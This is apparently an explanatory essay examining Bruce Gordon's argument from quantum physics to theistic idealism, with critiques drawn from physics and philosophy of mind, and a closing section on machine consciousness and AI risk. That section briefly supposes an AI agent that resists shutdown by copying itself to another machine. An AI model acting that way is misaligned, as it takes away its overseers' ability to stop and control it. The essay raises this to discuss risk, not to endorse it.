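Gordon's 2011 list of options left out the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. On this view, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality, and a single "universal wave function" describes all the branches. Many-worlds also avoids the conclusion that distant particles affect each other, because Bell's reasoning requires each measurement to have only one result. Gordon lists "every measurement has a result" among his assumptions, but he defends it only against the worry that detectors miss some particles.

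When his interviewer on Mind Matters asked about the many-worlds interpretation, Gordon raised two problems. If every result is certain to happen, it is unclear what a probability of 30% means. It is also unclear which of the many mathematically possible ways to divide the wave function gives the real branches. Defenders answer the second problem with decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings stops large objects from showing interference. This process picks out branches that look like the familiar world.

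The problem of probability is harder. The philosopher David Wallace has argued that a rational person who expected to branch would bet according to the usual quantum probabilities. Gordon said that "the jury is out" on whether such efforts can succeed. If the question is still open, many worlds remains a possible physical explanation, so Gordon can't yet conclude that there is none.

He also offered a theistic version, in which the universal wave function expresses God's complete knowledge of what is possible, and God makes one history real for everyone to share. Since only one history happens in this version, probabilities make sense again.

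This shows that a theist can use Everett's mathematics, but it is not evidence for theism, because the same equations fit a world without God. God's choices would also have to match the quantum probabilities very closely over many trials, and Gordon did not say why a mind acting for reasons would choose that way.

Superdeterminism drops a different assumption of Bell's, that the experimenters' choice of what to measure is independent of the particles' hidden properties. If something in the past fixed both, the correlations need no faster-than-light influence. Gordon admitted that he had not thought much about the idea. He guessed that it was a form of Bohm's theory or of many worlds, and worried that it would undermine moral responsibility. His guess was wrong, because superdeterminism is meant to explain the results locally and in a single world.

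A better objection to superdeterminism is that if nature could arrange the experimenters' choices, no randomised trial would be trustworthy, since any result could be explained away on the same grounds. In 2018 physicists used light from distant quasars to choose their measurements and still found the correlations, so any common cause would have had to act more than seven billion years ago. Gordon is therefore probably right to reject superdeterminism, but it remains logically possible.

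### Fields instead of particles

Many physicists would accept the results about location and say that the world consists of fields, which spread through space. Electrons would then be patterns in a field, so their lack of an exact place would not matter. Gordon cites a 2002 paper in which the philosophers Hans Halvorson and Rob Clifton extended Malament's result and closed several loopholes. But they also argued that quantum field theory explains why detectors appear to find particles. The paper therefore supports Gordon's claim that there are no localised particles, but it also offers the kind of physical account that he says is impossible.

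Gordon's answer draws on the philosopher David Baker, who argued that the leading field interpretation is mathematically equivalent to the Fock space description. If so, the best arguments against particles also count against that field interpretation. Gordon says this leaves a mathematical structure of possible observations. He argues that this structure is not physical, and that a structure has to be a structure of something.

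Baker's argument is a real difficulty for one way of understanding fields, but it doesn't show that physics describes nothing physical. Ontic structural realists hold that physical structure is all there is. Other philosophers think that something physical has the structure, even if nobody knows its inner nature. Gordon needs a further argument that only minds could underlie this structure.

He also appeals to the Reeh–Schlieder theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that operations in one small region of empty space can produce any state of the whole field. He calls this "a flagrant violation of microcausality", the rule that measurements too far apart for light to connect do not disturb each other. But the theorem holds in theories where this rule is also true. The operations can include keeping only the runs that gave a particular result, as when sorting the hits in the eraser experiment, and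 they do not let anyone change distant events at will.

### Must everything have an explanation?

If physics offers only probabilities, a naturalist can still say that no deeper explanation is needed. Van Fraassen and Arthur Fine, Gordon's dissertation adviser, have taken this view of the quantum correlations. Gordon thinks it is the only way for naturalists to avoid his conclusion, so the argument depends heavily on the principle of sufficient reason. He refers readers to a 2006 book by the philosopher Alexander Pruss for a full defence of the principle.

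Gordon objects to the philosopher David Lewis's view that the laws of nature are just the best summary of everything that happens. He says that this view leaves quantum correlations as coincidences on a vast scale. He compares them to identical essays handed in by two students who sit next to each other, which nobody would accept as a coincidence.

The analogy shows why it is reasonable to look for an explanation. But teachers suspect cheating because they know that students copy and that essays written independently differ. Nobody has similar experience of what lies behind quantum correlations, and there may be no explanation to find.

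In the 2024 essay, Gordon argues that denying the principle makes all knowledge impossible. If some things happen for no reason, he says, your present perceptions and memories might be among them. You could not call this unlikely, because an event without an explanation has no objective probability.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the start of his argument. Quantum events have no sufficient physical cause, yet physicists give them precise probabilities. A carbon-14 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, although nothing known to physics determines when it will. Gordon could reply that these probabilities are reliable only because God maintains them, but people can test them without knowing that, just as they can test whether their memories are accurate. Someone can therefore accept that a few things have no full explanation without doubting everything else.

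Gordon argues that if the principle is true, the laws of physics cannot be the final explanation, because they could have been different. He says the explanation must end in something that exists necessarily, and that this thing cannot be physical, since space, time, matter and energy did not have to exist. He also argues that it must be a mind that knows every possibility, because there may be no single best world and only a mind could choose among the options for reasons.

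Even some idealists reject the step to God. The Essentia Foundation introduced his essay with a note that idealism is "entirely compatible with naturalism". The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has also pressed a well-known problem with combining the principle and a necessary being. If God's reasons guarantee the choice of this world, this world had to exist and nothing in it is contingent. If they do not, something about the choice seems to lack a full explanation.

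Gordon would probably say that reasons can explain a free choice without making it inevitable, since he believes people's choices are free in this way. But if an explanation doesn't have to guarantee what it explains, a naturalist can say that quantum probabilities explain measurement results.

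## From physics to the mind, and what follows for AI

Gordon argues from quantum physics to a divine mind, but that argument doesn't settle what human minds are or which things have them. He took up those questions in interviews and book chapters from 2021 onwards. His answers bear on whether a machine could think, although he does not seem to have drawn a conclusion about that himself.

### Interviews and chapters on the mind

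The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor interviewed Gordon in April 2021 for two episodes of the Mind Matters podcast, *Bruce Gordon On Idealism and the Nature of Reality (Part I)* and *Bruce Gordon on Idealism and Quantum Physics (Part II)*. The Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence produces the podcast. According to ID The Future's *What Separates AI From the Qualities of the Human Mind*, the show seldom discusses intelligent design directly but often covers the nature of intelligence and what makes people unique.

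Egnor had heard Gordon defend idealism about a year earlier, at a conference on neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. He later said he arrived as "a rather passionate dualist", someone who thinks the mental and the physical are distinct, and left half persuaded of idealism.

Gordon also wrote a 40-page chapter on quantum theory and neuroscience, *Idealism and science* (2022), for a Routledge handbook. Two more of his chapters appeared in *Minding the Brain* (2023), a Discovery Institute Press anthology that the philosopher Angus Menuge edited with Brian Krouse and Robert Marks. Its contributors all think the mind is more than the brain. They disagree about much else, and the editors do not endorse every chapter, according to Mind Matters' *An Introduction to Minding the Brain*.

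Gordon's first chapter in the anthology, "Mind over Matter: Idealism Ascendant", compares idealism with other theories of mind. Marks mentioned the second, "Consciousness and Quantum Information", in a Mind Matters podcast episode about the book, *Minding the Brain* (2023), but moved straight on to Roger Penrose's theory that consciousness depends on quantum events that no computer program could reproduce. Gordon has reason to reject that theory because he denies that anything in the brain produces consciousness.

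In his 2024 essay, Gordon briefly discussed quantum information, though the argument in the chapter may differ. He called the mathematics of quantum physics "a hollow and merely quantitative informational architecture". He then argued that the experimenter's conscious self observes a superposition, such as the two-way current in a ring, without being part of it, and concluded that mental life "transcends quantum reality".

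But the laboratory's instruments are also outside the superposition, and nobody thinks that makes them immaterial. Nobody sees a current flow both ways at once, either. Physicists infer the superposition from many measurements, each with an ordinary result. In the many-worlds interpretation, an observer who measures the current joins the superposition, and each copy of the observer sees one definite outcome.

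Egnor later interviewed Gordon about "Idealism Ascendant". The *Beyond Materialism* episode of August 2025 combines those conversations, so Gordon made his remarks before that date. The first conversation originally ran as Mind Matters' *Mind Over Matter*, probably in 2024 or the first half of 2025, since Mind Matters lists it above an item that describes the 2023 anthology as "last year's".

### Ruling out the alternatives

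In these conversations Gordon argues for theistic idealism by elimination, finding a fault in each of the main rival theories of mind.

| Theory | What it holds | Gordon's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative physicalism | Beliefs and other mental states do not exist | Without beliefs, it is unclear what could be true or false |
| Reductive physicalism | Mental states are physical states | Physical states cannot be conscious or be about anything |
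| Non-reductive physicalism | Mental states depend on physical states but do not reduce to them | Beliefs would have no reliable connection to the world |
| Property dualism | Some physical things also have non-physical mental properties | Beliefs would have no effect on what people do |
| Hylomorphism | The soul is the form of the body | The soul and the whole person would both be thinking |
| Substance dualism | Soul and body are separate substances | In some versions, there would again be two thinkers |
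| Panpsychism | Mind is a basic feature of the physical world | It is unclear how tiny minds could combine into one |

An argument of this kind depends on a complete list of options. *A Landscape of Consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) sorts theories of consciousness into ten broad categories, including monism. Monism includes the view that mind and matter are both forms of something that is neither. Gordon mentions the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, whose position is related to this view, but treats him as an early panpsychist.

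The argument also depends on every rival view having a serious fault, and Gordon admits that some of his objections are limited. He concedes that it may be "a little bit unfair" to accuse eliminative physicalists of believing that there are no beliefs. They can answer that the accusation assumes beliefs exist. He instead presses them to say what kind of thing can be true or false.

Substance dualism is the hardest view to eliminate. Gordon told Egnor that he would not try very hard to change a dualist's mind. He objects that if a person is a union of soul and body, then both the soul and the union think, which makes two thinkers where there should be one. A dualist can avoid this by saying that only the soul thinks and the body is its instrument. To rule that out, Gordon needs his quantum argument that there is no material body for the soul to use.

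Idealism has one clear advantage over dualism. Dualists have to explain how a soul moves an arm, and why it moves that arm and nobody else's. Menuge, a dualist, has suggested that information passes between soul and body, since it can exist in both mental and physical forms. For Gordon, the arm is something that minds perceive, so he doesn't have to explain how two kinds of substance interact.

Panpsychists try to avoid the problem by putting mind into nature from the start. In Mind Matters' *Neuroscience, Quantum Physics, and the Nature of Reality* (2022), which reran the 2021 interviews, Gordon called the question of how the experiences of particles could add up to a human one "seemingly intractable". Other panpsychists start with a conscious universe of which each human mind is a part, but they have to explain why the parts feel separate. Gordon also argues from the principle of sufficient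 reason that even a conscious universe would need an explanation beyond itself, and he rejects the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup's idealism without God on the same ground.

This leaves Gordon's theistic idealism, which is close to the view of George Berkeley, an 18th-century Anglican bishop. Gordon suggests that finite minds need something like a material world because each has to see things from somewhere. He distinguishes his view from that of the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, an idealist who held that created minds are themselves only ideas in God's mind. Gordon agrees with Dembski that people are not just thoughts of God, an objection Dembski raised against the anthology's idealists, according to Salvo's *More Than Matter*.

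### Can a physical state be about something?

The most important step for machines is Gordon's argument against reductive physicalism, in which he alleges a category mistake. He treats consciousness and the capacity of mental states to be about something as parts of what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. But Chalmers's problem is why brain activity comes with any experience at all. How a state can be about something is a separate question, and physicalists have more to say about it.

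Functionalists answer that a mental state is a physical state with a particular causal role. The belief that it is raining is a state that rain usually causes and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads a person to pick up an umbrella. The state is about rain because of what causes it and what it does. Functionalists also have to explain mistakes, such as when a garden sprinkler causes the same belief. Many reply that evolution or learning shaped the state to respond to rain, and that it can fail to do this just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

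Critics doubt that this gives states a precise enough meaning. A frog snaps at flies and at small dark pellets, so it is hard to say whether its brain state is about flies or small dark things. Even so, functionalists have described how a physical state could be about something. Gordon needs to show where their account fails, and calling it a category mistake just assumes that it does. His objection has more force against physicalist accounts of experience, because someone could know everything that pain does and still ask why it hurts.

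Gordon objects that if non-reductive physicalism or property dualism is true, the brain's physical properties alone cause what a person does, so what the person believes makes no difference. He argues that nobody would then have reason to expect beliefs to be true, including belief in these theories.

A mental state that has no effects can still be accurate. A fuel gauge does nothing to the petrol in the tank, but it is reliable because the petrol moves the needle. Gordon also claims that no laws link the mental to the physical, which would leave beliefs without the regular connection to the world that they need to be reliable. Chalmers, a leading property dualist, thinks there are such laws. The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that strict laws connect the two, but held that every mental event is also a physical event, so beliefs do cause actions. His critics answer that in his theory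 only the physical features of a belief have any effect.

Gordon is right that the idea of experience having no effects is uncomfortable. If pain never affected the brain, people would complain of pain just as often without feeling any.

### Near-death reports and the brain

Gordon uses near-death reports mainly against the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, whose version of hylomorphism allows the soul to survive death in a diminished state. Gordon expects that a soul in this state could reason but would have no sensations. But some people who have come close to death describe vivid sights and sounds, and blind people have reportedly been able to see. Egnor gave the example of Pam Reynolds, whose surgeons in Phoenix cooled her body and stopped the blood flow to her brain for about 30 minutes. She later described events in the operating room.

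The timing of such experiences is hard to establish. The details that others confirmed in Reynolds's case, such as the sound of the bone saw, come from earlier in the operation, when she was under anaesthetic but her heart was still beating. The physician Sam Parnia led a study of more than 2,000 cardiac arrests, published in 2014, in which hospitals placed pictures on high shelves where only someone looking down could see them. No patient reported seeing one, but most of the arrests took place in rooms without a shelf, so the study was a weak test.

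Gordon calls this literature "anecdotal". If the reports are accurate, they support a soul that can perceive without the body. Many substance dualists also accept such a soul, so the reports do not favour idealism over dualism.

He also describes the link between brain and mind as "more of a correlation" than causation. Scientists usually distinguish correlation from causation by changing one thing and seeing whether the other changes. When an anaesthetist alters the brain, consciousness stops, and when a surgeon stimulates part of it, the patient may smell something that is not there. Gordon accepts that brain damage can shut down intellectual abilities.

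Gordon can still speak of a correlation between brains and experience, because he holds that God, and no material object, causes people's perceptions. But on this view fire does not cause burns either, a consequence that Berkeley accepted. The view therefore gives someone who is not already an idealist no special reason to doubt that brains cause experience.

### Integrated information theory

Gordon draws the same distinction when he discusses neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. In *What Is the Fundamental Nature of Consciousness?*, Tononi uses "phi" for the amount by which a system is more than the sum of its parts. In that theory, the more phi a system has, the more conscious it is. Two light sensors that never affect each other have no phi as a pair, however much each one detects.

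In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Gordon thought Tononi's research was valuable for finding which physical processes go with consciousness. He objected only that Tononi treats the causal properties of a physical system as if they were the experience itself.

Gordon also called Tononi a materialist, which is debatable. Tononi begins with the features of experience and works back to the kinds of physical system that could have them. Kuhn lists Tononi's theory separately from materialism.

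Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch argue from the theory that ordinary digital computers have almost no phi, whatever program they run, so even a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious. On their view, a machine with a different physical design could be conscious. Gordon's category-mistake argument, if sound, would rule out consciousness in both kinds of machine.

### Could God give a machine a mind?

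Gordon has made no known public statement about machine minds or AI risk. He mentions neither in the interviews with Egnor or in the 2024 essay, and none of the eight items that Mind Matters lists under his name is about AI. His chapter on quantum information may discuss computation. Otherwise, his view of machines can only be inferred.

Two of the anthology's editors have been much more definite. In the 2023 episode, Marks said that AI will never understand what it is doing, be creative or become sentient. He cited John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by matching them to cards in a filing cabinet. Menuge said that a computer is a complex collection of parts with no subject to do the understanding. Gordon might agree with both, but these are their arguments. Marks's claim about creativity can be tested. He said that a creative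 program would have to do something its programmers did not intend and could not explain, and AI systems that find new mathematical proofs make it harder to say that no program ever will.

If no physical system can think, then neither a computer nor a brain can. Gordon holds that people think because God has created immaterial minds and coordinates their experience with human bodies. God could presumably coordinate a mind with a machine as well.

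Alan Turing made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could give an elephant a soul, perhaps along with a better brain to serve it. He said that people who built thinking machines would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents are when they have children. Both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing had little respect for theological arguments but answered this one on its own terms.

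The reply works particularly well against an idealist such as Gordon, who told Egnor that animals, too, may have souls that survive death. Gordon could still say that God has given no sign of creating minds for machines, and that a living body is better suited to having one, but idealism does not settle what God has chosen to do. If God did give a machine a mind, the computational theory of mind would still be false on Gordon's view, because the soul, rather than the program, would do the thinking.

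Other idealists reach a firmer conclusion without appealing to God. In *The lunacy of 'machine consciousness'*, Kastrup rejects the idea that computers running AI software could be conscious. He believes living bodies are what individual minds look like from outside, and he sees no reason to think the same of silicon chips.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that computers will become conscious, but his reasons involve neither God nor idealism. He thinks consciousness may depend on being alive, because the brain's basic task is to keep the body within the narrow limits it needs to survive. If he is right, better software would not be enough, but an artificial system enough like a living thing might be conscious. Evidence about brains and bodies could support or weaken his view, whereas it is hard to see what evidence would show that God had withheld a soul from a machine.

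The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is less sure than any of them. He expects people to build systems that are conscious according to some respectable theories but not others, with no accepted way to decide. People could then wrong a being that matters by treating it as a tool, or sacrifice human interests for something that feels nothing. Gordon's argument by elimination would remove this uncertainty only if every step were secure.

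### What consciousness has to do with AI risk

Many arguments that AI is dangerous do not depend on whether it is conscious. The magazine Commonweal quotes a 2019 interview in which Chalmers distinguished intelligence from consciousness. He said intelligence concerns what a system can do and what outputs it produces from its inputs. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense without having any experience.

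Suppose developers train an AI system to complete long tasks and give it control of a company's computers. If it can predict that a shutdown would leave a task unfinished, it may act to prevent the shutdown, for example by copying itself to another machine. This requires it to predict consequences and choose between actions. The company would face the same problem whether or not the system felt anything.

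Safety researchers can describe the danger without the word "goal" by saying that such a system tends to choose actions that keep it running. A chess program, similarly, wins games whether or not it wants to win. The description would therefore still hold if someone used Gordon's view of intentionality to object that the system has no real goals, since nothing inside it is about anything.

The objection would matter more if a machine without a mind could not reason well. Egnor came close to this idea in the 2021 interviews when he noted that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had never found a seizure that forced a patient to do calculus. Egnor took this as evidence that the intellect is immaterial. Gordon was sympathetic, although he thought idealism could explain it as well as hylomorphism. But computers do calculus well. Gordon could answer that they only manipulate symbols and understand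 nothing. That would defend his view of the mind, but it would also concede that a system can get the right results without a mind, which is enough for the risk arguments.

Gordon's views would matter more in deciding who is to blame when an AI system causes harm. He told Egnor that people are morally responsible only for choices that they controlled and that nothing determined. By that standard, a computer whose program and inputs determine everything it does is not responsible for the harm, and any blame belongs to the people who built or deployed it.
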